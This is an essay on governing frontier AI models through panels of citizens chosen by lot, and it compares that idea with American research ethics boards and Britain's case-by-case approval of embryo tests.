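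A veto helps a panel bargain only if the panel might go either way. A developer that expects approval whatever it does has no reason to add safeguards, and neither does one that expects refusal. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* predicts that the public would probably end the whole enterprise if people could vote on it. It cites a 2026 Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. But general worry about AI is poor evidence of how people would vote on one model after hearing about its uses and safeguards. The Cambridge residents, for example, allowed the research that had alarmed their city.

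### What a panel learns from cases

People often find out what they value by having to choose. Suppose a panel begins with the view that no model should explain how viruses become more infectious. At the hearing for a model called Osprey, a vaccine researcher shows that her work depends on that knowledge. Members realise they care who is asking as well as what the model explains, and they approve Osprey for verified laboratories. When a later model, Heron, comes before them, they ask how it differs from Osprey instead of starting again from a theory of risk.

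Sunstein defended this way of reasoning in *Problems with Rules* (1995). He argued that the rule of law, properly understood, allows officials or judges to make some law when they apply it. He also thought that case-by-case reasoning could have a democratic basis. It suits people who have limited time and different values, because they can make decisions without first settling their deepest disagreements.

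Other legal scholars doubt that single cases are a good source of general lessons. In *The Trouble with Cases*, Frederick Schauer and Richard Zeckhauser mainly object that lawsuits don't fairly represent the problems a policy will have to cover, so a court can decide a dispute correctly and still draw a bad rule from it. Compulsory review avoids part of this problem, because the panel would see every frontier model and not just the disputed ones. But it would still see them in whatever order companies submitted them, and a harmless first model could make the panel less strict with a dangerous second one.

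Schauer has also warned that judges want to do right by the people in front of them, which can distort the rule they make. At a hearing on Osprey, the people in the room would include its developer and perhaps patients hoping for a new drug, but not the victims of an attack that hasn't happened. Hearings might therefore lean towards approval, unless the law paid someone to argue for refusal.

The trial jury is a poor model for learning, because jurors usually give no reasons and never meet again. A panel that learned from its cases would have to write down its reasons and keep some experienced members, as NICE's council did. Over time, those reasons would start to work as criteria. Sunstein later became more sceptical of deciding narrowly. His *Problems with Minimalism* (2006) examined Supreme Court Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's preference for rulings that stuck closely to the facts. He concluded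 that such rulings can put a heavy burden on those who decide the next case, and may cause more errors than a broad rule. He thought a general preference for narrow rulings was no easier to defend than a general preference for rules.

### What the proposals would have citizens approve

Several proposals would give citizens chosen by lot some power over AI, but hardly any include a detailed plan requiring their approval for each training run or release.

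The Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority, or AIRA, is the scheme with the most elaborate institutions. The proposal is unsigned and undated, but people on Landemore's course probably wrote it in spring 2023, because it cites a lecture she gave at Yale that February and its writers last consulted a source on 26 April. AIRA's legislature would be a General Assembly of 1,170 people, six from each of 195 countries. Organisers would pick six random places in each country and recruit one person in each place. A new assembly would meet in person for two weeks whenever the agenda required it, and would pass rules by a two-thirds vote. Experts could speak but not vote.

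A Governance Committee of 25 specialists would then decide whether companies had complied, and would punish those that had not. The assembly would confirm the committee's members, also by a two-thirds vote. The writers rejected choosing them by lot because they thought the committee's work needed efficiency more than deliberation. International arbitrators would settle disputes, with each side naming one and those two choosing a third. The system would bind only companies that had accepted AIRA's authority, and the writers hoped companies would do so to win customers' trust. Although the writers talk of public control, AIRA is a way of setting criteria in advance, because citizens would never vote on a model.

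Antoine Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a reply to essays on how advanced AI could leave ordinary people powerless, comes closer. Vergne proposes several juries chosen by lot and working in parallel. One would handle safety review, and others would take the economic transition, rights and justice, and the global commons. Another jury would resolve conflicts between them, and a public record would hold every hearing, vote and expert brief. Members could use AI assistants to translate evidence and look for counter-arguments. Vergne doesn't say whether the safety jury would review individual models such as Osprey or general policy, or whether a company would have to obey it. He expects such panels to reconvene quickly, which a standing review of models would require.

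Other designs have citizens approve something more concrete than a principle, but still not a model. Frazier's *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a developer trains its models to follow. Companies, research groups and members of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit constitutions for consideration. A federal body would report on how models trained under each chosen constitution behaved, and could call the council back if new AI abilities made a constitution inadequate. A company that refused all three could still release its models, but would lose access to federal contracts that required one.

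One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes that citizens' assemblies set the goals and the unacceptable risks for a global body, and that experts turn these into standards. It compares the assembly to Congress, which doesn't approve individual military missions. In 2023, Sam Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an AI agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines one by one. Landemore and colleagues objected that neither had mentioned the public. But they wanted a global assembly to set boundaries and local ones to write policy, and did not ask for citizens to take part in approving models.

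The best-known demand for public permission came in October 2025, in a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The first signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

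The statement shares sign-off's central idea that the answer is no until the public says yes. But it concerns a whole kind of AI, and lifting the ban once could cover every later model. It also doesn't say who would judge whether the public had agreed. An online petition, *We Did Not Consent*, asks for citizen juries and "referendum-style processes" on whether and how to pursue human-level general AI, but doesn't work out how they would decide.

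The voting rule could decide the outcome before any hearing. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. A randomly drawn jury of twelve would have a 0.7¹², or about 1.4%, chance of including nobody with that view. If the jury had to be unanimous, it would almost never grant permission unless jurors changed their minds. A panel of forty that decided by majority would have about twelve members with that view, who would need to persuade eight others to block approval.

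## Research ethics boards: case-by-case approval with lay members

Medical research already has the kind of detailed approval procedure that most of the AI proposals lack. In the United States, a doctor generally cannot enrol patients in a trial of a new drug until an institutional review board (IRB) has approved the plan. The board is traditionally based at the hospital or university doing the research, and at least one member must come from outside science. It can refuse a study, demand changes or stop one already under way. American boards review many thousands of studies a year and are the largest working system in which lay people help to approve individual projects.

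### Who sits on a board

Between 1932 and 1972, the US Public Health Service followed several hundred Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors did not tell the men their diagnosis, and withheld penicillin after it had become the standard treatment. The press exposed the study in 1972, and two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which made review boards a condition of federal health research grants. According to the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), policy makers required researchers to satisfy a representative board at their own institution instead of enforcing ethical standards from a central office.

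Since 1991 most federal departments have shared one set of regulations, the Common Rule, for research that they fund or conduct. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for trials of the products it regulates. A technology company that experiments on its own users with its own money usually falls outside both.

Section 46.107 of the US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires a board to have at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must be concerned mainly with science, at least one mainly with nonscientific matters, and at least one must have no tie to the institution, either directly or through close family. Members with a conflicting interest in a study can answer the board's questions about it but cannot otherwise take part in the review. The board may invite outside specialists, who have no vote.

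The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, has confirmed that one person can fill both the nonscientist and outsider seats on a board. A board of five can therefore legally have only one lay member, meaning someone with no professional stake or specialist training in the subject. It can even have none, because the hospital's own lawyer counts as a nonscientist and a biologist from another university counts as an outsider.

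Community members have very different backgrounds. Sarah George, a community member at the University of Utah, has worked as a nanny for 20 years and has two children with complex medical needs. Butcher (2020), in *Community Member's Perspective*, describes joining the board of Ochsner, a Louisiana health system, to represent the public after more than 50 years as a research scientist.

Klitzman interviewed 46 board chairs, administrators and members between 2007 and 2009 for *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, and found that boards often recruit community members by word of mouth. Many of the community members his interviewees described were retired professionals, such as lawyers and social workers. Two national advisory bodies recommended that members of the public make up at least a quarter of each board, according to the National Academies, but the Common Rule still sets no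 minimum share.

### From application to approval

Suppose a researcher wants to try an unlicensed blood-pressure drug on 200 patients. The board must discuss the trial at a meeting attended by a majority of its members, including at least one nonscientist, and a majority of those present must vote for it. On a board of 15, eight members make a quorum, so five votes can approve the trial. The board cannot approve it without a nonscientist present, but the other members can outvote that person. The quorum rule doesn't require the board's outside member to attend.

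Section 46.111 lists what the board must establish before it approves a study. The researcher must avoid unnecessary risk, for example by using blood tests that the patients' doctors would order anyway. The remaining risk must be reasonable in relation to any benefit to the patients and the importance of what researchers may learn. The researcher must choose patients fairly, obtain and document their informed consent, and make suitable arrangements to monitor safety and protect privacy. Children, prisoners and other people who are easily pressured need additional safeguards.

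These criteria set no numerical limit on risk. In Kaplow's terms, "reasonable" is a standard, and each board decides what it means for each study. Ethics review is therefore a mixed system, in which the government writes general criteria in advance and a board with at least one nonscientist applies them case by case.

Full review would be a waste of effort for many studies, so the Common Rule provides two lighter routes.

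| Route | Example | Who decides | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | trial of an unlicensed drug | majority of the members at a meeting | approve, require changes or refuse |
| Expedited review | low-risk study of a type on a federal list, or a minor change to an approved study | the chair, or experienced members chosen by the chair | approve, require changes or refer to the full board |
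| Exemption | anonymous survey, or a taste test of ordinary food | usually the institution's staff | let the study go ahead, in some cases after a limited check by the board |

Expedited review is for studies with no more than minimal risk, meaning that any harm is no more likely or severe than in daily life or a routine medical examination. The reviewer can approve a study alone but cannot refuse one. This protects researchers from a hostile reviewer, though a careless one can still put patients at risk. The board must keep all its members informed of studies approved this way.

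If the full board refuses a study, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. Hospital managers may block a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one it has refused. The board's minutes must record the votes, the reasons for requiring changes and any points in dispute. The board reviews most of the riskier studies again at least once a year, and can suspend a study if the researcher breaks the board's conditions or patients suffer unexpected serious harm.

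### Changes, emergencies and shared studies

Approval covers only the study the researcher described. If she later wants to double the dose, she must get the board's approval first. The chair can approve a minor change, such as an extra question on a form, through expedited review.

The one exception allows a researcher to make a change before the board approves it when the change is necessary to remove an apparent immediate hazard to the people in the study. If several patients collapse, she can halve the dose or stop giving the drug, and tell the board afterwards. The FDA's rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, contain the same exception. The exception doesn't cover changes that would only make the trial faster or cheaper, and it doesn't mention danger to anyone outside the study, such as a patient's family.

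In the past, if 40 hospitals took part in a trial, 40 boards might each review the same plan and ask for different changes to the consent form. Since January 2020, the Common Rule has required American institutions that collaborate on a study to rely on one board for the part done in the United States. A federal department can make an exception if it documents why a single board would be unsuitable, and some laws, including tribal laws, require more than one review.

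This rule favours central boards, many of them commercial, which review studies for institutions across the country. *Shining a Light on IRB Decisions* (2026), published by the Association of Clinical Research Professionals (ACRP), reports that some hold as many as 20 meetings a week, with at least five items on each agenda. At that rate, a board considers at least 100 items a week, so case-by-case approval can handle a large volume if the organisation has enough members and staff.

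A commercial board, however, earns its fees from the people whose work it reviews, and they can take their business elsewhere. Outsiders also find it hard to judge how well these boards work. When researchers asked 49 single boards for access between 2015 and 2017, only 20 agreed to take part in any way, and the four largest commercial boards all refused.

### Britain's committees

Britain gives lay people a larger share of the seats and makes its committees more independent of researchers. Researchers who want to recruit patients through the National Health Service (NHS) apply to a research ethics committee. In England, these committees answer to a national body, the Health Research Authority, instead of the hospital running the study. One committee's opinion covers every NHS site in the country.

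At least a third of each committee's members must be lay. At least half of these lay members must never have been health or care professionals or carried out research, a test that would exclude a retired scientist such as Butcher. A committee of 15 would need at least five lay members, including at least three who passed the stricter test. If all 15 voted and a simple majority decided, five lay members would need three others to join them to block a study.

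Unlike the American regulations, the British rules include deadlines. A committee normally has 60 days to give its opinion on a new study and 35 days for a substantial change, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the researcher. Since April 2026, drug trials have had a faster timetable, with a first response due within 30 days. British researchers may also take urgent safety measures immediately, and in a drug trial they must then notify the committee within days.

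These rules show that lay people can help decide individual cases under a deadline, but not that lay members have a third of the influence. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) reports that some members in one British study could not clearly say whether they counted as "expert" or "lay".

### Approval times and refusals

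American figures on approval times are old and cover few places. Relias Media's *Study analyzes impact of investigator attendance on IRB review efficiency* describes how researchers at one university followed 125 study plans from submission to approval around 2008. The mean time was 75 days and the median 64. On average, each plan went to 1.8 meetings, and the board and the researcher exchanged 5.6 letters or emails about it. The averages did not differ significantly between boards that invited researchers to their meetings and boards that didn't.

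The members probably spent very little of those two months discussing the study. Boards at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, typically consider six to eight studies in a meeting of 60 to 75 minutes, or roughly 8 to 12 minutes each. The comparison is rough because the hospitals are different, but it suggests that most of the delay comes from preparing files, waiting for a place on the agenda and exchanging corrections, so a faster vote would save little time.

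Outright refusals appear to be rare. According to the AAUP, a 1990s study prepared for the NIH found that boards rejected few proposals but approved fewer than 20% as submitted. The National Academies describe an earlier national survey in which boards changed half of the projects or asked for more information about them. Recent national figures are hard to find.

These figures fit the argument that a veto gives a panel bargaining power, since researchers who need approval do change their plans. A low refusal rate could also mean that researchers abandon or rewrite studies they expect to be refused before they apply, or that boards are too lenient. Refusal counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

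Lidz and colleagues recorded 104 reviews by 20 ethics boards at 10 large medical institutions. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports that boards asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of these reviews, and that criticism of the scientific design was not uncommon. But in half of the reviews nobody compared the study's risks with its benefits, although a board must find that balance reasonable before it approves a study. In 21% of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, nobody discussed how to reduce the risk.

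Reviewers may have settled a point in their written notes, so silence in a meeting doesn't prove that nobody considered it. The pattern should still worry anyone designing an AI panel. Everybody can read and improve a consent form, but weighing an uncertain harm against an uncertain benefit is harder, and it is easier to leave to somebody else.

Little is known about whether boards make research safer. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* describes a 2011 systematic review by Lura Abbott and Christine Grady, which covered 43 studies of American boards. They found that boards varied in how they applied federal guidance, and that evidence on the quality and effectiveness of reviews was missing. In 2022, Tumilty and colleagues searched the literature for work on who sits on boards and what they know. They found 38 studies, few of which examined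 how membership affects decisions.

### What lay members do in the meeting

A board usually assigns each study to one or more reviewers, who read the file closely and introduce it to the other members. For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012), Lidz, Simon and colleagues recorded 17 meetings at large medical research centres and interviewed 15 community (lay) members and 152 other members and staff. Community members were rarely the primary reviewer and hesitated to take on the job. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in the same position.

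When community members had no assigned role, however, they contributed markedly more to the discussion than other members without one. They concentrated on the information given to patients in the consent form. As reviewers, they were also more likely than their colleagues to raise confidentiality. Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members offered a nonscientific reading of the studies under review more than they represented a community.

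Having more members doesn't necessarily produce more discussion. Candilis, Lidz and colleagues examined board meetings at eight of the 25 American medical centres that received the most NIH money, and found that chairs and primary reviewers contributed substantially while the other members said little. Some surveys put the average board at 15 members or more, and they suggest that smaller boards might do the same work equally well. That may be true of boards that depend on designated reviewers, but it would be a poor reason to shrink a sortition panel, which needs enough members to reflect the population.

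Surveys of how lay members feel give a mixed picture. Klitzman cites a survey of 32 nonscientific and unaffiliated members from 11 boards, 88% of whom had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists. Of these members, 72% had advanced degrees, and they had served for an average of more than eight years. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* covers 28 nonscientists on the NIH's own boards, of whom 89% responded. They, however, said they contributed actively and felt that others listened to them, and nearly three-quarters saw the consent form as their main duty. Both surveys were small and relied on self-reports, and their findings may not conflict, since a member can usually feel heard but sometimes feel intimidated.

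It is much harder to say how often a lay member changes a decision. One chair told Klitzman that his board gave community members' views extra weight when deciding whether to postpone a study, and would postpone it if the consent form was unclear. The interviews show that this can happen but not how common it is, particularly since only one of the 46 interviewees was a nonscientific member. Tumilty and colleagues found repeated reports of doctors and scientists dominating discussions and of lay members relying on them for everything except the consent form.

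Tumilty and colleagues cite a study in which healthy people rated typical research risks higher than federal regulations would classify them. Adding one or two lay members to a board of scientists may not change its decisions much, but an all-citizen panel could well be stricter.

### Applying the ethics-board model to Osprey

Several of the procedures would suit a panel on frontier models. It could review major releases in full, let a few experienced members approve minor updates, and exempt changes that plainly don't affect safety. The exception for immediate hazards would let Osprey's developer switch off a dangerous feature at once, but not add a new ability. The exception would have to cover danger to anyone, since most of the people Osprey might harm would never have used it.

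Somebody would also have to write the list of minor changes. The US health department must reconsider its list for expedited review at least every eight years, a schedule that would be far too slow for AI.

The evidence about lay members is harder to apply to citizen panels. On most ethics boards they are a small minority and are not chosen by lot. Lay members would hold every vote on a sortition panel of forty, so scientists could not outvote them. But the scientists who presented Osprey's file could still dominate the discussion. Members might then spend their time on what they could judge confidently, such as whether the warnings to users were clear, and accept the evaluators' view of whether Osprey could help someone make a weapon. The panel could counter this by requiring every member to give a view on the main risk before discussing anything else.

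Keeping records would not be enough for a citizen panel to learn from its past cases. The Common Rule requires boards to keep minutes for at least three years. But in interviews for *Institutional community engagement leader perspectives on supporting ethical community-engaged research*, university staff who support research done jointly with communities described boards that treated familiar questions as new, partly because of staff turnover. Boards have also reached different verdicts on the same study. A citizen panel that changed its members often would depend even more on permanent staff to find earlier cases and show them to members.

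Copying the American board's position would be a mistake. The closest equivalent would be a committee inside Osprey's developer, with one member from outside the company and one who wasn't an engineer. The other members would have colleagues who depended on the release, and perhaps shares whose value did too. A commercial board chosen by the developer would have a similar problem. Britain's national committees are a better precedent because the researcher's employer doesn't appoint the members or run the meeting.

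The largest difference between an ethics board and a panel on frontier models is whom each would protect. Suppose a university gives novices access to Osprey to find out whether it helps them with difficult laboratory work. An ethics board would ask whether the novices might spill something harmful, whether they understood what they were agreeing to and whether the researchers would keep their data private. Under section 46.111, the board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained among the risks it weighs. A panel on frontier models would exist mainly to consider those effects, including what a stranger might later do with the same help.

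Ethics boards also rely on informed consent to help protect patients. The board decides whether a researcher may offer a study to patients, and each patient can then decline or leave at any time. This gives patients some protection if the board accepts slightly too much risk, though a frightened patient may find it hard to refuse or leave. People who might die in an attack that Osprey had made easier would not have that choice.

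## Embryo testing in Britain: approval condition by condition

Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), approves embryo testing one inherited disease at a time. A committee decides whether each disease meets a general test of seriousness written by Parliament. Once the committee has approved a disease, any clinic with a licence to test embryos can test for it without further approval. An American ethics board, by contrast, decides on every study separately, even if it approved a nearly identical one the month before.

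Embryo testing is part of IVF. Embryologists fertilise several eggs in the laboratory, remove one or more cells from each embryo and look for the faulty gene that runs in the family. The doctor then transfers an embryo without the disease to the womb.

### Parliament's test and the people who apply it

Under the 1990 Act, which Parliament amended in 2008, clinics may test embryos for only five purposes. They may look for faults that could prevent a live birth, such as a wrong number of chromosomes (*Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 Explanatory Notes*, 2008). They may match an embryo's tissue to a sick sibling, settle doubts about whose eggs or sperm made the embryo, and find out its sex where a serious disease mainly affects one sex. The fifth purpose, looking for a particular inherited disease, takes up most of the committee's time.

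A clinic may test an embryo for an inherited disease only if there is a "particular risk" that the embryo has it. The regulator, HFEA, explains in BioNews' *Why PGT-P is not lawful in the UK* that this means the patients or their family are known carriers. HFEA must also be satisfied that people with the abnormality face a significant risk of a serious disability, illness or other medical condition. Parliament ruled out testing for height or eye colour, but it did not define "serious" or put a number on "significant", and left HFEA to judge each disease.

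Parliament also set rules for who makes these decisions. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, doctors, people who work with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, and people who commission or fund research on them must together make up at least a third but fewer than half of HFEA's board, not counting the chair and deputy chair. In January 2026 the board had nine lay and five professional members, according to the papers for HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026) of 11 March. Ministers appoint the members, so they are not a cross-section of the public. The lay members include a former bishop and a professor of medical law.

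The board leaves decisions about diseases to its Statutory Approvals Committee, which meets monthly. Five members usually attend, and three are enough for a decision.

### One application, from clinic to minutes

In May 2025 the committee considered a request from a clinic in Exeter to test for 17-beta hydroxysteroid dehydrogenase III deficiency, a rare hormone disorder. People with male chromosomes who have it make too little testosterone, and many look like girls at birth. At puberty their bodies become more masculine, sometimes after they have grown up as girls.

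According to the minutes, HFEA's *Statutory Approvals Committee* (2025), the committee members had the clinic's application, an anonymous review by an outside expert, and the minutes of a 2010 decision on a similar disorder. Genetic Alliance UK, a charity for people with genetic conditions, sent a statement on how the disorder affects patients and their families, which arrived after the other papers had gone out. A specialist adviser and a lawyer also attended.

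Three of the five members were doctors, including the chair, Frances Flinter, a geneticist. The others were Graham James, the former bishop, and Anya Sizer, who has advocated for fertility patients. The rule that keeps professionals in a minority applies to the board as a whole, so professionals can outnumber lay members at a committee meeting.

Members first considered the risk of an embryo being affected. If both parents carry one faulty copy of the gene, each embryo has a one in four chance of inheriting two. The committee counted only embryos with male chromosomes as affected, which made the risk one in eight for each pregnancy. Members then considered penetrance, the proportion of people with two faulty copies who develop the condition. The reviewer thought it was close to 100% in genetic males but could not give a figure for genetic females. Some genetic females have irregular periods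 and reduced fertility, while others may have symptoms so mild that they go undiagnosed.

The disorder has no cure. The committee expected that many patients would need several painful operations and lifelong hormone treatment, and noted the risks of infertility and testicular cancer. It judged the disorder by its worst symptoms, found it serious and approved testing. It also approved testing to identify male embryos with two faulty copies of the gene.

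The committee could instead have refused, or adjourned to ask for more information. HFEA's *SAC decision trees* (2025) requires members to explain their reasoning on risk and seriousness, and to state exactly what HFEA should add to the list. Flinter signed the minutes on 17 June, three weeks after the meeting.

The committee approves a test for every family with the disorder, so the next couple would not need the committee's approval. They would still decide with their doctors whether to use the test. Under HFEA's code of practice, clinics should discuss with the people seeking treatment how serious the condition is in their case.

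### Volume, time and refusals

HFEA had approved embryo testing for 2,001 conditions by the end of 2025. In January 2016 there were 438, according to HFEA's *Authority papers* (2026) for its May meeting. The committee considered 57 applications to test for inherited diseases in 2025 and approved 96%, so about two failed. It added more conditions to the list (111) than it had applications because it often approves similar diseases at the same time on its adviser's recommendation. In December it refused a clinic's application to test for an inherited anaemia.

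As with ethics boards, a low refusal rate doesn't show that the committee is lenient. Only 12 of the 66 clinics licensed to test embryos applied in 2025, and five clinics contracted to provide the test for the National Health Service (NHS) sent in 86% of the applications, so most came from clinics that know what the committee wants.

HFEA aims to process applications in 60 working days on average, or about 12 weeks. The seven it completed in May 2026 took between 50 and 69 working days, according to the papers for HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026) of 1 July. The monthly average exceeded the target in nine of the twelve months to May, though never by more than seven days. Only the first family to ask about a disease has to wait for the committee, whereas every family would have to wait if HFEA approved each case separately.

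Clinics made 84 applications in the year to March 2026, up from 45 the year before. HFEA staff reported that the committee was still getting through its agendas comfortably, but suggested recruiting extra members or redesigning the process if the rise continued. The board has since moved simple requests to import or export eggs, sperm and embryos from the committee to a panel of staff.

### Two treatments without a list

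If a boy has a blood disease that a transplant could cure, his parents may want an embryo whose tissue matches his, so that doctors can treat him with stem cells from the baby's umbilical cord. The HFEA does not use a list for tissue matching. It must approve each family separately, even if it has allowed other families to do this for the same disease.

HFEA let the Hashmi family test embryos for a tissue match with their son because the test would also protect the new child from his inherited disease. In 2002 it refused the Whitakers, whose son's illness did not appear to be inherited, because the test would benefit only him. The Whitakers went to Chicago for treatment, and HFEA dropped the distinction in 2004.

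Individual approval doesn't guarantee that lay people take part. The HFEA's May 2026 papers describe tissue matching as a matter for the Statutory Approvals Committee, but a panel of three HFEA employees approved the two most recent requests on 3 February.

Mitochondrial donation also needs separate approval for each patient. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mother. To avoid passing on a mitochondrial disease, embryologists move the parents' genetic material from their fertilised egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The child has a tiny amount of DNA from the donor, and a daughter could pass it on.

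Only one clinic, in Newcastle, has a licence for the treatment, and regulations from 2015 require HFEA to approve each woman by name. The committee considered one request in 2024. In 2025 it considered five and approved them all. HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting* (2025) connect the increase with papers published that summer, in which the Newcastle team reported eight births. In December 2025 the committee approved treatment for a woman with a mutation that can cause Leigh syndrome, a severe brain disease, but another woman with the same mutation would need her own approval.

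Most women who carry a mitochondrial disease have a mixture of healthy and faulty mitochondria, and the proportions can differ widely even between sisters. The committee therefore can't judge from the name of the mutation how likely a woman is to have a seriously ill child. It can usually learn much more from the name of an ordinary inherited disease, which is why a list works better for those diseases.

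### Disputes over what is serious

Critics have long worried that HFEA will gradually broaden its idea of a serious condition. The growth of the list is weak evidence for this, because one decision can add several diseases and the newer ones tend to be very rare. Flinter told the board that the committee was seeing increasingly rare conditions, according to HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 11 March 2026* (2026).

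A policy the HFEA adopted in 2006 is better evidence. It agreed in principle that clinics could test embryos for genes that greatly raise the risk of breast, ovarian or bowel cancer. These cancers usually develop in adulthood, some people with the genes never get them, and doctors can often treat them. Earlier approvals had mostly concerned diseases that were nearly certain to develop, often in childhood. The defence of the policy is that a family that has lost several women in their forties to breast cancer has good reason to call the disease serious.

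Parliament's other limits are easier to apply. Some American companies offer polygenic scores, which combine many small genetic effects to estimate an embryo's chance of conditions such as heart disease. The HFEA says using them to choose embryos is unlawful in Britain because they don't identify a particular abnormality, so it didn't have to decide whether heart disease is serious.

Another problem with judging a disease by its worst symptoms is that a listing also lets parents avoid mild cases, since the same faulty gene can affect two people very differently. The committee has little choice, because nobody can usually tell from an embryo how severe the disease will be. It leaves the family and the clinic to consider that uncertainty. Families who have lived with a disease know a lot about it, but the clinic may earn money from the test.

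The committee can also approve a test for a single family, which lets it help that family without deciding for everybody else. It did this in January 2026 for an inherited kidney cancer and in May for a disorder linked to the ITSN1 gene. Neither condition had a number in OMIM, the standard catalogue of genetic conditions. But a missing number doesn't rule out general approval, which the committee gave in January to another disorder without one.

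Disabled people have raised a more basic objection, that an official list of diseases worth avoiding implies that people with those diseases would be better off not existing. The usual reply is that listing a disease only permits a test, which nobody has to use. This is incomplete, because the 2008 amendments also forbid clinics from preferring an embryo known to have a serious abnormality over one not known to have it. That year, Deaf campaigners protested that a deaf couple who would welcome a deaf child could not choose one, while hearing couples could choose to avoid one.

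The Exeter decision shows how hard it can be to separate a condition from how society treats it. Some intersex advocates regard variations in sex development as healthy differences, and blame much of the suffering on stigma and on surgery intended to make children look typical. The committee counted operations and psychological distress among its reasons for calling the disorder serious. Someone who thought most of those operations were unnecessary might reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. The committee hears patients' views through the charity's statement, but no rule requires it to have a disabled member.

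### How the list ages

An approval applies to every clinic and influences later cases, as the 2010 minutes in the Exeter file did. The list is a less useful record of what HFEA won't accept. HFEA's *PGT-M conditions*, the web page with the list, says a disease may be missing simply because no British clinic has ever applied to test for it. A clinic has to look through old minutes to find out why the committee refused a similar condition.

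Approvals can also stay in force after the reasons for them no longer apply. HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 25 September 2025* (2025) explain that HFEA reviews the list because a disease may stop being serious when the NHS has a good treatment for it. In 2013 HFEA promised to do this every five years. It finished a review in 2017 and should have started another in 2022, but it didn't tell clinics that the work had begun until September 2025. In May 2026 Flinter expected results in the autumn. In the meantime, clinics could keep testing for every disease on the list.

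The oldest problem was an approval for "chromosomal rearrangements (various)", which HFEA gave before the current law took effect in 2009. In a rearrangement, pieces of chromosome are missing, duplicated or in the wrong place. HFEA approved the whole group, so clinics didn't need to apply for each type. Tests later became able to detect tiny changes with little or no known effect on health, and clinics began asking about missing fragments that were "technically approved" although nobody knew whether they did any harm.

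HFEA staff concluded that some of this testing might be unlawful because nobody had checked whether each abnormality was serious enough. In May 2026 the board agreed to remove the group approval after a transition period. The staff had surveyed clinics and testing companies and expected most of the testing to continue under the separate purpose of avoiding failed pregnancies. Clinics would probably have to apply to the committee for a few other cases.

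Cheaper genome sequencing has created another problem because a clinic can now check an embryo for many listed diseases at once. The law allows some extra testing once there is a particular risk of one disease. But testing every embryo for all 2,000 would amount to screening, which the committee never considered when it approved the diseases one by one. Patients also could not give informed consent to so many tests, because a counsellor would have to explain each disease. In May the board agreed in principle to allow tests for some additional diseases, but asked to see the detailed guidance before it went to clinics.

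### Approving a class of AI models

A citizen panel could approve a class of AI models in a similar way. Say Osprey's developer wants to help verified laboratories design vaccines. The panel holds a hearing on that use and approves it for any model that meets certain conditions. The model must score below a fixed level on tests of weapons knowledge, its developer must check who the users are, and outside evaluators must confirm both. When Heron's developer meets the same conditions the next spring, it can offer the same service without a new hearing.

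The panel would then decide a concrete question, and its answer would apply to many models. A legislature could take Parliament's role by defining the general test and leaving the panel to apply it. Companies might hold back, though, hoping a rival would go first and bear the cost of the hearing. The panel could reduce this problem by considering some classes on its own initiative.

Somebody would have to decide whether a new model belonged to an approved class. The HFEA's scientific advisers make similar decisions about laboratory techniques. In June 2026 they decided that an existing approval for maturing eggs in the laboratory did not cover a new version that used fresh eggs from ovarian tissue, so a clinic would have to apply to use the new version. A company might similarly ask whether approval for vaccine design covered a model that could also operate laboratory robots. If the answer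 was unclear, the safe rule would be to require a new hearing.

The panel would also need to know how companies used its approvals. Clinics in Western Australia, which has a list like Britain's, no longer need to apply to test for listed conditions. But they must keep records of their tests for annual reporting, according to the Reproductive Technology Council's *Preimplantation Genetic Testing Approved Conditions List* (2024). A company could report each model it released under a class approval, along with its test results and any incidents.

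The comparison with AI fails because a genetic disease stays much the same from one family to the next. Treatments improve, but the disease that the Exeter clinic asked about in 2025 will have the same cause and untreated symptoms in 2035. The category "models that help with vaccine design" could include a model that answers questions today and one that plans and runs the experiments next year. The HFEA's group approval went wrong even though only the tests had changed. A class of AI models would change faster, and companies would have a strong commercial reason to describe new models in terms that fitted the old approval.

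Combinations would also be harder to manage. The panel might separately approve one class of models for chemistry advice and another for ordering laboratory supplies, but a single model that did both could help someone make a poison and buy the ingredients. The HFEA has a similar difficulty with tests for many diseases at once, but there the main danger is that parents discard healthy embryos or make choices they don't understand.

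Access to services abroad would also weaken the system. The HFEA's chair, Julia Chain, has spoken about patients who send their embryos' genetic data abroad, especially to the United States, for polygenic scores that are illegal in Britain. According to BioNews' *Remarks from the fertility regulator*, they then ask their British clinic to use the embryo with the best score. The HFEA can forbid the clinic from doing so because the embryo is in Britain. It would be much harder to stop people using a foreign AI model over the internet.

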